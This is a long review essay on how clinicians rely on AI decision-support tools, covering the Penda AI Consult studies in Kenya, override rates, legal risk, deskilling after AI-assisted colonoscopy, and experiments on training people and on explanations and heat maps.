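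Clinicians used the tool in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 115 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, most often an inappropriate drug. In 62% of consultations, the clinician changed nothing in response to the advice.

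Clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%). The advice also led them to remove or reduce a risk in their own notes in 118 cases, but that was only about one in five of the cases where the panel saw such a risk. (The paper's abstract describes all 118 as full corrections, but its results table shows that some were partial.) Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians took up harmful and beneficial advice unequally.

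The comparison may exaggerate the problem. In 37 of the harmful responses, the AI's error was omitting an important possible diagnosis. A clinician who had also missed that diagnosis and changed nothing could look as if she had adopted the AI's mistake. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice.

The number of responses judged harmful also depends on who reviews them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier audit in which Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of responses were harmful by that team's standard, the chance of finding none in the 99 cases with enough information would be about 1 in 3,000. If the team counted only what the later panel called major safety concerns (2.5% of responses), the chance would be about 1 in 12. The team was probably more lenient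 than the panel, and might also have judged some of the clinicians' decisions differently.

### Why clinicians left red warnings unresolved

Penda's audit found many cases of clinicians not acting on correct advice, so the company redesigned the tool. Since January 2025, AI Consult has checked clinicians' notes in the background as they work. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow mark means there is a comment they can choose to read. A red warning opens on the screen and they must acknowledge it, but they don't have to change their decision.

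Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have shown. This comparison, which most override data lack, shows how often clinicians would have ended up agreeing with the software without seeing its warnings. Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of the authors work there.

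At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one red warning unresolved, so showing the warnings to clinicians had made little difference. Many of these warnings may have gone unresolved for reasons other than distrust, even though the pattern looks like under-reliance on a large scale. When Penda's staff watched clinicians at work, they found that the software was often too slow to give feedback in time and that some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines.

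Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and Penda began to coach its clinicians. Managers and respected colleagues explained the tool's strengths and limitations, and clinical leaders presented real cases in which acting on a red warning had improved care. Clinicians also learned how often they left warnings unresolved and how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. Because the technical changes and the coaching came close together, the study can't separate their effects.

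This training is hard to classify. Discussing the tool's limitations resembles failure-specific training, but clinical leaders presented cases in which the AI was right. The ranking rewarded clinicians for resolving warnings, whether or not the warnings were correct. By the end, at least a tenth of the clinicians left no warnings unresolved, which could reflect excellent judgement or complete deference to the AI.

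The quality of care seems to have improved. Korom and colleagues had 108 doctors rate the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Based on the paper's figures, that works out to diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits instead of 35%, and treatment errors in about 50% instead of 57%. In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. The ratings are noisy, since two doctors rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than they would by chance.

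The ratings also show which warnings deserved attention. For each category, the table gives the share of visits with an error, broken down by the colour of the AI's final response.

| Final response | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

Errors in diagnosis and treatment were much more common after a red response than after a green one. The colour made no clear difference for tests, although there were few red responses about them. So a clinician who ignored a warning about her choice of tests was not obviously wrong. Even when a treatment warning stayed red, the raters found no treatment error in about a third of visits, so it was probably reasonable to ignore some of these warnings.

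Clinicians also noticed patterns in the false alarms. One complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Failure-specific training could cover cases like this and also teach clinicians to give less weight to warnings about tests. Coaching them to clear every red warning would teach them to give such warnings more weight.

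The clinicians' first drafts improved too. The share of visits in which the first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned to write notes that drew fewer red responses. By the end, the AI group's notes were longer (about 600 characters against 490), and the doctors who rated their care saw only the notes.

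Visits also took longer with the AI tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Better notes without a clear benefit to patients

Four days after that study ended, a randomised trial of AI Consult began in the same network. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and compared outcomes for 9,347 patients over 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

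After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the result depends on this adjustment because the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the other. The researchers estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients.

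Reviewers again preferred the notes of clinicians who had AI, and more often judged those clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. This did not lead to a clear benefit for patients, for several possible reasons. Treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement. Agweyu and colleagues point out that Penda already audited its clinicians' work regularly, and that clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could share what they learned. Some clinicians in the comparison group may have used AI Consult in the earlier study. Finally, better notes may make little difference to most patients' recovery.

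The trial also provides the most direct evidence on reliance. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, 4% neutral, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. It then judged whether each clinician's response to the warning was justified. These counts come from the paper's flow diagram:

| Clinician's response to the advice | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
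| Followed it fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 |

The panel thus considered 214 of the 232 outright refusals (92%) unjustified. Unlike the doctors who saw mostly false sepsis alerts, these clinicians were rejecting advice that was usually good. This is strong evidence of under-reliance in everyday care, though reviewers may not have known when a patient had declined a test or the clinic had run out of a drug. Clinicians followed advice without justification in only 15 cases, but the panel reviewed only red warnings, so it would not have counted problems the AI failed to flag.

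Most of the unjustified responses were partial, and a record of only "accepted" or "overridden" would not capture them. The override rate in this sample is 23% if only outright refusals count as overrides, and about 80% if anything less than full compliance counts.

Clinicians had no special incentive to follow the warnings during the trial. The researchers think uneven use may have weakened the tool's effect on patients, but they did not test whether more coaching would have helped. Some patients probably did benefit. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her detect an infant's heart defect she says she would otherwise have missed. Such a case may greatly affect a clinician's trust in the tool, even though it barely changes the average result of a trial with thousands of patients.

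### What an override rate can't show

During the first month of the 2025 rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit to a clinician in the AI group. AI Consult had generated several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them, because at that stage the warnings did not always appear on the screen and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them. A log of the warnings alone would make it look as if the clinician had ignored good advice.

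Sánchez suggests that hospitals study override rates, but warns against judging performance by them alone. A rate near zero may mean that clinicians accept everything uncritically, or that the tool is accurate, the cases are simple or the workflow leaves no chance to disagree. A high rate may come from alert fatigue, with clinicians ignoring warnings because there are too many, rather than from careful checking.

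Laboratory research on algorithm aversion suggests that clinicians might abandon a useful tool after one bad mistake. None of these deployments provides a clear example, but the studies can't rule it out because they did not follow individual clinicians before and after a memorable error. Some evidence suggests that poor advice damages confidence more gradually. In their safety review, Agweyu and colleagues cite research in Kenya in which clinicians said that recommendations for unavailable drugs, or for treatments outside the local protocol, had undermined their confidence in the technology.

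### Legal risk on both sides

A clinician may also follow or reject advice because she fears being blamed. Courts usually judge negligence by comparing a doctor's conduct with customary practice, and there is no settled custom for AI yet. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for the misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information if she rejects a correct one.

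As long as few doctors use AI, a doctor's legally safer choice may be to do what she would have done without it, even if the software is more accurate. If its use becomes customary, rejecting its advice could become the legally riskier choice. Neither pressure depends on whether the advice is right for the patient, so the law could change how often doctors follow AI without making them better at telling good advice from bad. A doctor might also order extra tests to protect herself, although Sánchez notes that nobody has yet tested this prediction.

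NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol, cited by Sánchez. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the software made it.

Such records would make override rates much easier to interpret, since they could show whether a doctor considered a warning before rejecting it or never read it. But if the software requires a written reason only when a doctor disagrees, agreeing becomes quicker, and doctors may follow more wrong advice to save time.

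### Keeping the skill to check

A tool can help patients on balance even if clinicians rely on it imperfectly. The best evidence for this comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

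The researchers also counted interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, because finding more cancers at screening does not prove that radiologists missed fewer. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which was enough to show that AI-supported reading was no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In the British eye-tracking experiment, readers did much worse on cancers that the AI had missed. If the Swedish radiologists had the same weakness, the gains on other cancers outweighed it. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of cancers that would never have caused harm.

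Over time, clinicians who work with AI every day might become worse at working without it, and so at noticing what it misses. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists, working without AI, found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

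The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers did not randomly assign procedures to the periods before and after the AI arrived, and the patients or workload may have changed between the two. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after its introduction may also have differed from those who had one before. Three months is too short to show whether any loss of skill would last.

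If the loss is real, it has to be weighed against the gain when the AI is on. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, similar tools raised the detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points. With gains of that size, and a loss of 6 points whenever the AI is off, a department that used AI in more than 30–40% of procedures would find more adenomas overall than one that never used it. This rough estimate combines results from different hospitals and assumes that doctors who have lost some skill benefit from the AI as much as those in the trials did.

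The Polish study measured how well doctors search for growths without AI help, a skill that matters most when the AI marks nothing. It did not test whether they had become worse at judging spots the AI had marked. A department could therefore find that its doctors still dismiss false alarms well but have become more likely to make omission errors.

At Penda, by contrast, clinicians made fewer mistakes in their first drafts as they gained experience with the tool. This may be because AI Consult gives feedback after the clinician has written something down, whereas colonoscopy software marks the screen while the doctor is still searching. But Korom and colleagues did not measure how the clinicians performed once the tool was switched off.

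## Experiments on training people to work with fallible advice

Penda coached its clinicians and sped up its software at about the same time, so the effect of the coaching is unknown. An experiment can isolate the effect of training by giving everyone the same tool and training only some of them. Researchers have tried general warnings, overall accuracy figures and practice with specific failures. Most of these experiments were outside medicine, with students or members of the public.

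### Practice with missed alarms

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) provides the clearest comparison of a warning with practice. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system much like the one in Reichenbach and colleagues' later experiment. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid at any time by opening system readings, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds. They also had to log a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared, so they had to fit checking around other tasks.

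On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On the second, they practised with the aid on ten faults. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout practice. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute block so they would know what they had missed.

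A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed. The aid raised no alarm for the 10th and 13th faults, misdiagnosed the 14th, and handled the rest correctly.

The first time the aid failed to signal a fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned did not notice the fault in time, compared with 18.2% of those who had practised with missed alarms. The second time, the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%. The wrong diagnosis at the end misled 74% of the students, with almost no difference between the groups.

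The groups were small. Bahner and colleagues excluded one student for not following instructions, and their percentages fit 8 of 10 warned students and 2 of 11 practised ones missing the first silent fault. The warned group should have had 12 members, and Bahner and colleagues don't explain the missing two. Even if both had noticed the fault, the difference between 8 in 12 and 2 in 11 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

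The difference disappeared at the second silent fault because the warned students had improved, not because the others had forgotten their training. The warned students seem to have learned from missing a real fault what the other group had learned in practice. Practice lets clinicians make their first miss in an exercise rather than in a hospital, where a patient may be harmed and the clinician may never learn from it.

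### What the students learned

In the quiet periods before faults, the practised students opened about a third more readings than the warned students (19.1 a minute against 14.4). Once an alarm had sounded, both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the diagnosis, so the practised students had not become more suspicious of the aid's diagnoses. They had seen the aid fail on two faults in ten, which gave them reason to think it less accurate overall. If that were all they had learned, they should have become more suspicious of its diagnoses too.

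Bahner and colleagues also describe a companion experiment from 2006, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead of failing to raise alarms. Students who had seen these errors later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that failures might occur, but they did not check the system more often while the aid reported no problem.

| Failures in training | Checking while no alarm sounds | Checking a diagnosis |
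|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | More | No clear change |
| Wrong diagnoses | No clear change | More |

Reichenbach and colleagues' results fit the bottom row of the table, since students who had seen an early wrong diagnosis were less likely to accept another wrong one later. The top right and bottom left cells are less certain, because a moderate effect can be missed with groups of about a dozen students, and the 2006 finding about quiet periods came from an exploratory analysis.

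Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the tool performs. For breast-screening software, this would mean practising on both the software's false marks and the cancers it failed to mark. A course that covered only false marks might not have prevented the missed cancers in Taib and colleagues' experiment.

It is less clear how the practice worked. Students who caught the first silent fault had not been checking noticeably more than those who missed it, so the extra checking may not be why they caught it. Checking was more strongly linked to rejecting the wrong diagnosis. Students who rejected it had looked at 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it.

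Checking didn't always help. About a fifth of the students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis (about three people) had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Only telling them to check more would not have helped, but practice in interpreting the readings might have.

The experiment also provides little evidence about under-reliance, because the aid never raised a false alarm and Bahner and colleagues did not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses. Students took the test on the same day as the practice, so nobody knows whether the benefit would have lasted a month.

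### Whether distrust spreads

Training people on a tool's weaknesses does little harm if they distrust only the function that failed. But if their distrust spreads to the tool's other functions, they may reject good advice from those and lose what they gained, as could happen to the radiologist in the 1,000-scan example.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found that distrust did spread. They asked people running a simulated industrial process to rate their trust in its automation. When people lost trust in one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another function of that component less, but their distrust did not extend to a separate, independent component. The alarms and diagnoses in the life-support experiments came from a single aid, so if the same pattern had held, the students would have become wary of both.

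The results may conflict partly because Muir and Moray reported ratings of trust, while Bahner and colleagues counted clicks. A student could come to trust the diagnoses less and still check them no more than before, especially with other tasks waiting. The older result is also uncertain. *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Lee and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed, but doesn't specify which findings the new data contradicted.

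In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people worked with an AI that generated diagrams, with its error rate set at 10%, 30% or 50%. The more errors participants saw, the less they used the AI, but errors on easy diagrams did not put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones. To give learners enough practice with errors, a course has to include far more of them than learners will meet at work, so they may leave with too low an opinion of the tool. Aggregate accuracy training could correct this by telling them the tool's real error rate alongside the practice.

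Two years after the missed-alarm experiment, Manzey co-wrote an influential review that sounds much more pessimistic, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010). They concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, the insufficient monitoring of automation that arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention.

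This is compatible with the experiments if "prevented" means eliminated. Nearly one in five of the practised students still missed each silent fault, and most of them accepted the wrong diagnosis. But a course that cut missed faults from 80% to 18% would be useful to a hospital even if the bias remained. "Simple practice" also differs from practice with planned failures. The warned students had worked through ten faults with an aid that never failed, and most of them then missed the first fault it didn't report.

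### Finding misplaced trust and describing it

The engineers who built the life-support simulation knew how its aid would fail because they had programmed the failures. With a real AI system, someone has to discover the failure patterns before people can be taught to recognize them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that finds these patterns automatically, describes them in words and teaches them to users.

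In one task, people decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. First, 25 people judged photographs without AI and then with it. This gave the researchers data on what people answered alone for each photograph, whether they tended to use the AI, and whether the person or the AI was right. The AI was the better choice when it was right and the person was wrong.

Next, a program converts every photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar photographs have similar lists. An algorithm searches for groups of neighbouring photographs where a single rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would improve on what people already do. It measures the improvement like this:

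Gain = errors people make in the group now − errors they would make by following the rule

Suppose people make 30 errors on 100 photographs of empty roads at night, and would make 12 if they always used the AI. The rule "use the AI" then has a gain of 18. If the AI performs very poorly on snowy roads but everybody already ignores it there, the rule "ignore the AI" has a gain of zero and isn't worth teaching. The method therefore looks for cases where people trust the AI too much or too little, rather than all cases where the AI fails. The algorithm also limits the size of each group and requires most of the photographs in a group to call for the same action. It adds groups one at a time, calculating each gain as if people already followed the rules found so far.

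A language model then describes each group, starting with captions from 15 photographs inside the group and 5 outside. The program looks for counterexamples, such as a photograph that fits the description but lies outside the group, and the model revises its description. In one example, the first description mentioned highways at night in various kinds of weather. After a counterexample showed a busy city street at night, the model added that the highway was uncongested.

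Each short lesson covers one group. The learner judges one photograph with the AI's advice and finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then sees the description of the group, the recommended action, the accuracy of people and the AI within that group, and more photographs. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

The written descriptions were a response to an earlier experiment by members of the same team, in which learners had to work out the patterns themselves. Only half of the learners described the patterns accurately. That half performed better afterwards, although they may simply have been more capable or attentive.

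### One task improved and the other did not

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on traffic lights and on multiple-choice exam questions, where the AI was GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. The participants were crowd workers, about 50 in each group. All saw a card with information about the AI, including its average accuracy. Some groups also had the lessons, and some saw a rule on screen during the test whenever it applied to the case.

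| | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, card only | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Card and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Card, lessons and rules on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Card and rules on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Card and simpler lessons | 80.4% | Not tested |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, the only statistically significant improvement over the card alone. People who had the lessons also pressed the "Use AI" button more often, for 25.5% of photographs instead of 16.5%. Using the AI more often can't alone explain the gain, because the AI and the unaided participants were about equally accurate. Following the AI more often at random would have left accuracy at around 79%.

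The participants may have learned when to use the AI, or they may have become better at spotting blurred traffic lights. The simpler lessons were meant to rule out the second explanation. They used groups found by a different method and gave feedback on each example without describing the pattern. People who took them did not do significantly better than people who had only the card. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 2, so the experiment can't show that the full lessons were better than ordinary practice with feedback.

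The comparison between the card and the lessons is still one of the closest to a test of training on specific failures against training on overall accuracy. All participants knew that the AI was right 78% of the time and people 72%. The card also listed the AI's accuracy on several kinds of photograph, but some of these figures were hard to use, such as 62% for photographs with one to four traffic lights. Someone deciding whether a photograph contains a traffic light can't know that it belongs in this category until she has answered the question. Knowing about a failure mode helps people decide when to trust a tool only if they can recognise the affected cases beforehand. A radiologist can use a warning that the AI is poor on dense tissue, because she can see the density first. A warning that it is poor on small cancers may help her decide what to search for, but not which of the AI's all-clears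 to doubt.

On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference. Showing rules without lessons seemed to reduce accuracy by about 5 points, but the drop was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the 20-point gap in accuracy between people and the AI may explain why the lessons didn't help. Knowing that the AI is weak on a question is little use to someone who can't answer it herself. They add that GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that it lacked the information to answer, which already warned people about some of its errors.

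### Inaccurate lessons and misapplied ones

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the exam lessons had failed. They judged whether a pattern was worth teaching by two measures:

- Coverage = the AI's errors in the group ÷ all its errors
- Error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

In the 1,000-scan example, 40 of the AI's 100 errors fall on the 100 dense scans, so coverage is 40% and the error ratio is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. Stringham and colleagues set their threshold at 0.5, meaning the AI is wrong in at least a third of cases, and note that medicine may need a lower one.

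By this standard, GPT-3.5's errors had patterns worth teaching. All the mathematics subjects examined met it, as did two health subjects that accounted for 36.7% of the model's errors on health questions. But Mozannar and colleagues' method described these patterns poorly. On a scale where 5 is a perfect match, its descriptions averaged 2.4 for mathematics and 2.7 for health. Simply giving another language model the wrong answers and asking what they had in common produced scores of 4.5 and 3.5, so the learners may have been taught the wrong lessons.

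A second possibility is that they learned something the test couldn't detect. Stringham and colleagues gave the original questions and descriptions to 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants decided whether they would use the AI for each question, but didn't answer any. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when the AI would fail. The study had no untrained group, and participants saw the same questions before and after the lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from having already thought about them.

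The results for individual subjects are more worrying. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but it fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning, from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, and also on statistics and anatomy. Stringham and colleagues think that people applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. A radiologist could make the same mistake by applying a lesson about dense tissue to every breast that looked slightly dense. Distrust can therefore also spread because people misunderstand where a weakness ends.

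Better AI models may also have fewer error patterns to teach. On a set of school mathematics problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 had five patterns above the threshold, covering 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2%. A learner has less to remember with GPT-4o, but the lesson can't help with nearly 90% of its errors. These figures cover only two older models and one set of problems.

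### Telling people about weaknesses without practice

Practice takes time, and describing the AI's behavior to people may be enough. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) came close to directly comparing the two kinds of information. In the study, 225 online workers spotted fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. In each task, one group worked without AI, and a second used an AI that they were told was 90% accurate. A third group had the same AI and the same figure, but for 10 of the 30 cases also saw how accurate the AI was on cases of that type. The researchers had chosen types on which it did much worse than average.

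The descriptions could improve accuracy in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's mistakes on the types of case where it was weak, and they tended to rely on it more for other cases. The second effect is the opposite of spreading distrust, and it makes sense because a person who knows where the AI is weak has more reason to trust it elsewhere. The benefits were not universal and depended on how obvious the AI's mistakes already were and whether people could find the right answer once they knew the AI was wrong. The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI.

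Participants saw these descriptions beside the cases, so they didn't have to remember a lesson or decide whether it applied, which is where Stringham and colleagues' learners seem to have gone wrong. The experiment therefore tested a display more than a form of training. With only 25 people in each group, it was also too small to give precise estimates for a single task.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave their information beforehand. They recruited 418 people in the UK and showed each of them 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma. Every prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Everyone learned the system's overall accuracy, then received one of five introductions:

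- no examples
- two examples of confident predictions
- two examples of unconfident predictions
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction even though the lesion was the same

Participants then used sliders to rate how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how likely it was to be accurate. The study measured trust rather than reliance, because participants made no decisions about the lesions.

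According to the abstract, only the disclosure of limitations in the fifth introduction reliably affected calibration. The discussion describes the differences as "inconsistent", which is more accurate. Compared with no examples, the disclosure made a significant difference to calibration on three of six benchmarks for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. It had no effect on a general trust questionnaire once the analysis allowed for differences between participants. Whether people had seen good or bad examples made no detectable difference, and their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

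Even where the disclosure worked, it may not have helped people tell good predictions from bad ones. Ventura and colleagues compared each person's average rating with the AI's performance across all 15 cases. This measures overall trust, not the ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, so someone who rated every prediction at 70 would count as perfectly calibrated if the AI was 70% accurate. The lesson was also hard to apply because participants could not see which images would have produced a different prediction after a small change.

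Ventura and colleagues argue that the cases people saw mattered more than the introductions. Differences between the five sets of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust was, while the introductions added about 3%. But some of that 31% comes from how calibration was measured. Even if everyone gave the same ratings regardless of what they saw, people with an unusually accurate or inaccurate set would be further from the benchmark. The sets of cases explained only 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introductions added about the same amount.

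### Doctors asked to judge the advice

*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tested an intervention on 20 doctors in Japan. Each doctor read 20 patient histories collected by AI Monshin, a program that questions patients on a tablet and lists ten possible diagnoses. The doctors had three minutes per case to suggest up to three diagnoses of their own. The AI's list included the correct diagnosis in exactly half of the cases.

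Ten of the doctors also had to decide, for each case, whether the list contained the correct diagnosis. The researchers called this trust calibration, but it involved no teaching or feedback. These ten doctors included the correct diagnosis among their own suggestions in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval makes a benefit of more than about 4 percentage points unlikely, whereas the researchers had designed the study to detect a benefit of 15 points.

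The doctors' answers to the question show how hard they found it.

| | List contained the diagnosis | List did not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thought it did | 87 | 64 |
| Doctor thought it did not | 13 | 36 |

One group rejected only 13 of 100 good lists but accepted 64 of 100 bad ones. Afterwards, they estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group, although this difference could also be due to chance. The prompt gave them a reason to think about the AI's reliability but no new information about it.

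When doctors judged the list correctly, they gave the right diagnosis in 54.5% of cases, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues present accurate calibration as contributing to accurate diagnosis. But accurate diagnosis could equally improve calibration, because a doctor who has worked out the diagnosis only has to look for it on the list.

### The missing trial in clinicians

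No published trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to learn either a tool's overall accuracy or its specific failures and then compared how they handled its advice. A fuller search of the medical literature might find one. Qazi and colleagues' trial doesn't allow this comparison because every doctor in it had taken the same AI literacy course. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review of software that plans cancer treatment, lists training on situation-specific reliability as a possible way to prevent automation bias but describes no test of it.

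Pathology would be a good place to run such a trial. Four of the six slides behind the shared misses in Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues' study showed tissue cut at an awkward angle. Researchers could teach half of a group of pathologists to recognise such slides, and tell the other half the AI's overall accuracy and give them the same amount of practice on ordinary slides. The test would have to include awkwardly cut slides that the AI had read correctly, to identify pathologists who had learned to distrust the AI on all such slides. It would also need slides with kinds of AI error that the training had not covered, because the life-support experiments give little reason to expect practice with one kind of failure to protect against another.

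## Experiments on explanations and heat maps

Training has to prepare clinicians for an AI's mistakes in advance, but an explanation comes with each piece of advice and might expose a mistake in that case. For an image, the explanation is often a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the AI's answer. Some tools show similar images from earlier cases instead, and language models can write out reasons for a diagnosis.

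When most of an AI's advice is right, an explanation can raise clinicians' average accuracy just by making them follow more of it, right or wrong, without helping them tell the two apart. To detect this, researchers need to compare advice with and without explanations and report the effects separately for right and wrong advice.

### Heat maps and biased predictions

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure, using written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

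The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. With heat maps, the loss was about 9 points, and the 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Yet clinicians could have spotted the fault from some of the maps, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

This result is some evidence against the idea that easy checks prevent over-reliance, since a doctor can quickly see that a map is highlighting bone instead of lung. But to benefit from that check, she also has to know that the map shows what influenced the AI, and that an AI can base its answer on something irrelevant. A short lesson on that kind of error might have made the maps more useful.

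In 2024, the Radiological Society of North America reported a chest X-ray study in which highlighting regions of the image led doctors to trust the AI's advice faster, whether or not it was right. This saves time when the advice is right, but the doctors also accepted wrong advice faster, which suggests that they were not using the highlighted regions to check it.

### Reasons that make all advice more convincing

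In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the two effects separately. They recruited 257 medical students in Wuhan, who each answered 15 exam questions about patients. For each question, students divided 100% among five possible answers, saw advice from GPT-4o, then divided it again. About half of the students, chosen at random, also got a short written explanation. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time, and the students had been right 62% of the time in an earlier test without AI.

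When the advice was right, explanations raised the average probability that students gave to the correct answer from 87.4% to 93.7%. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered that probability from 14.3% to 9.4%. (An undated draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6 instead of 6.3 and 4.9.) Because the advice was usually right, explanations produced a net gain of 3.3 points. If the gain and loss stayed the same, explanations would raise students' average accuracy with any AI that was right more than 44% of the time.

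To tell whether explanations improved discrimination, we have to look at cases where the student and the AI could correct each other. The table shows the average probability students finally assigned to the correct answer.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Student wrong at first, AI right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Student right at first, AI wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |

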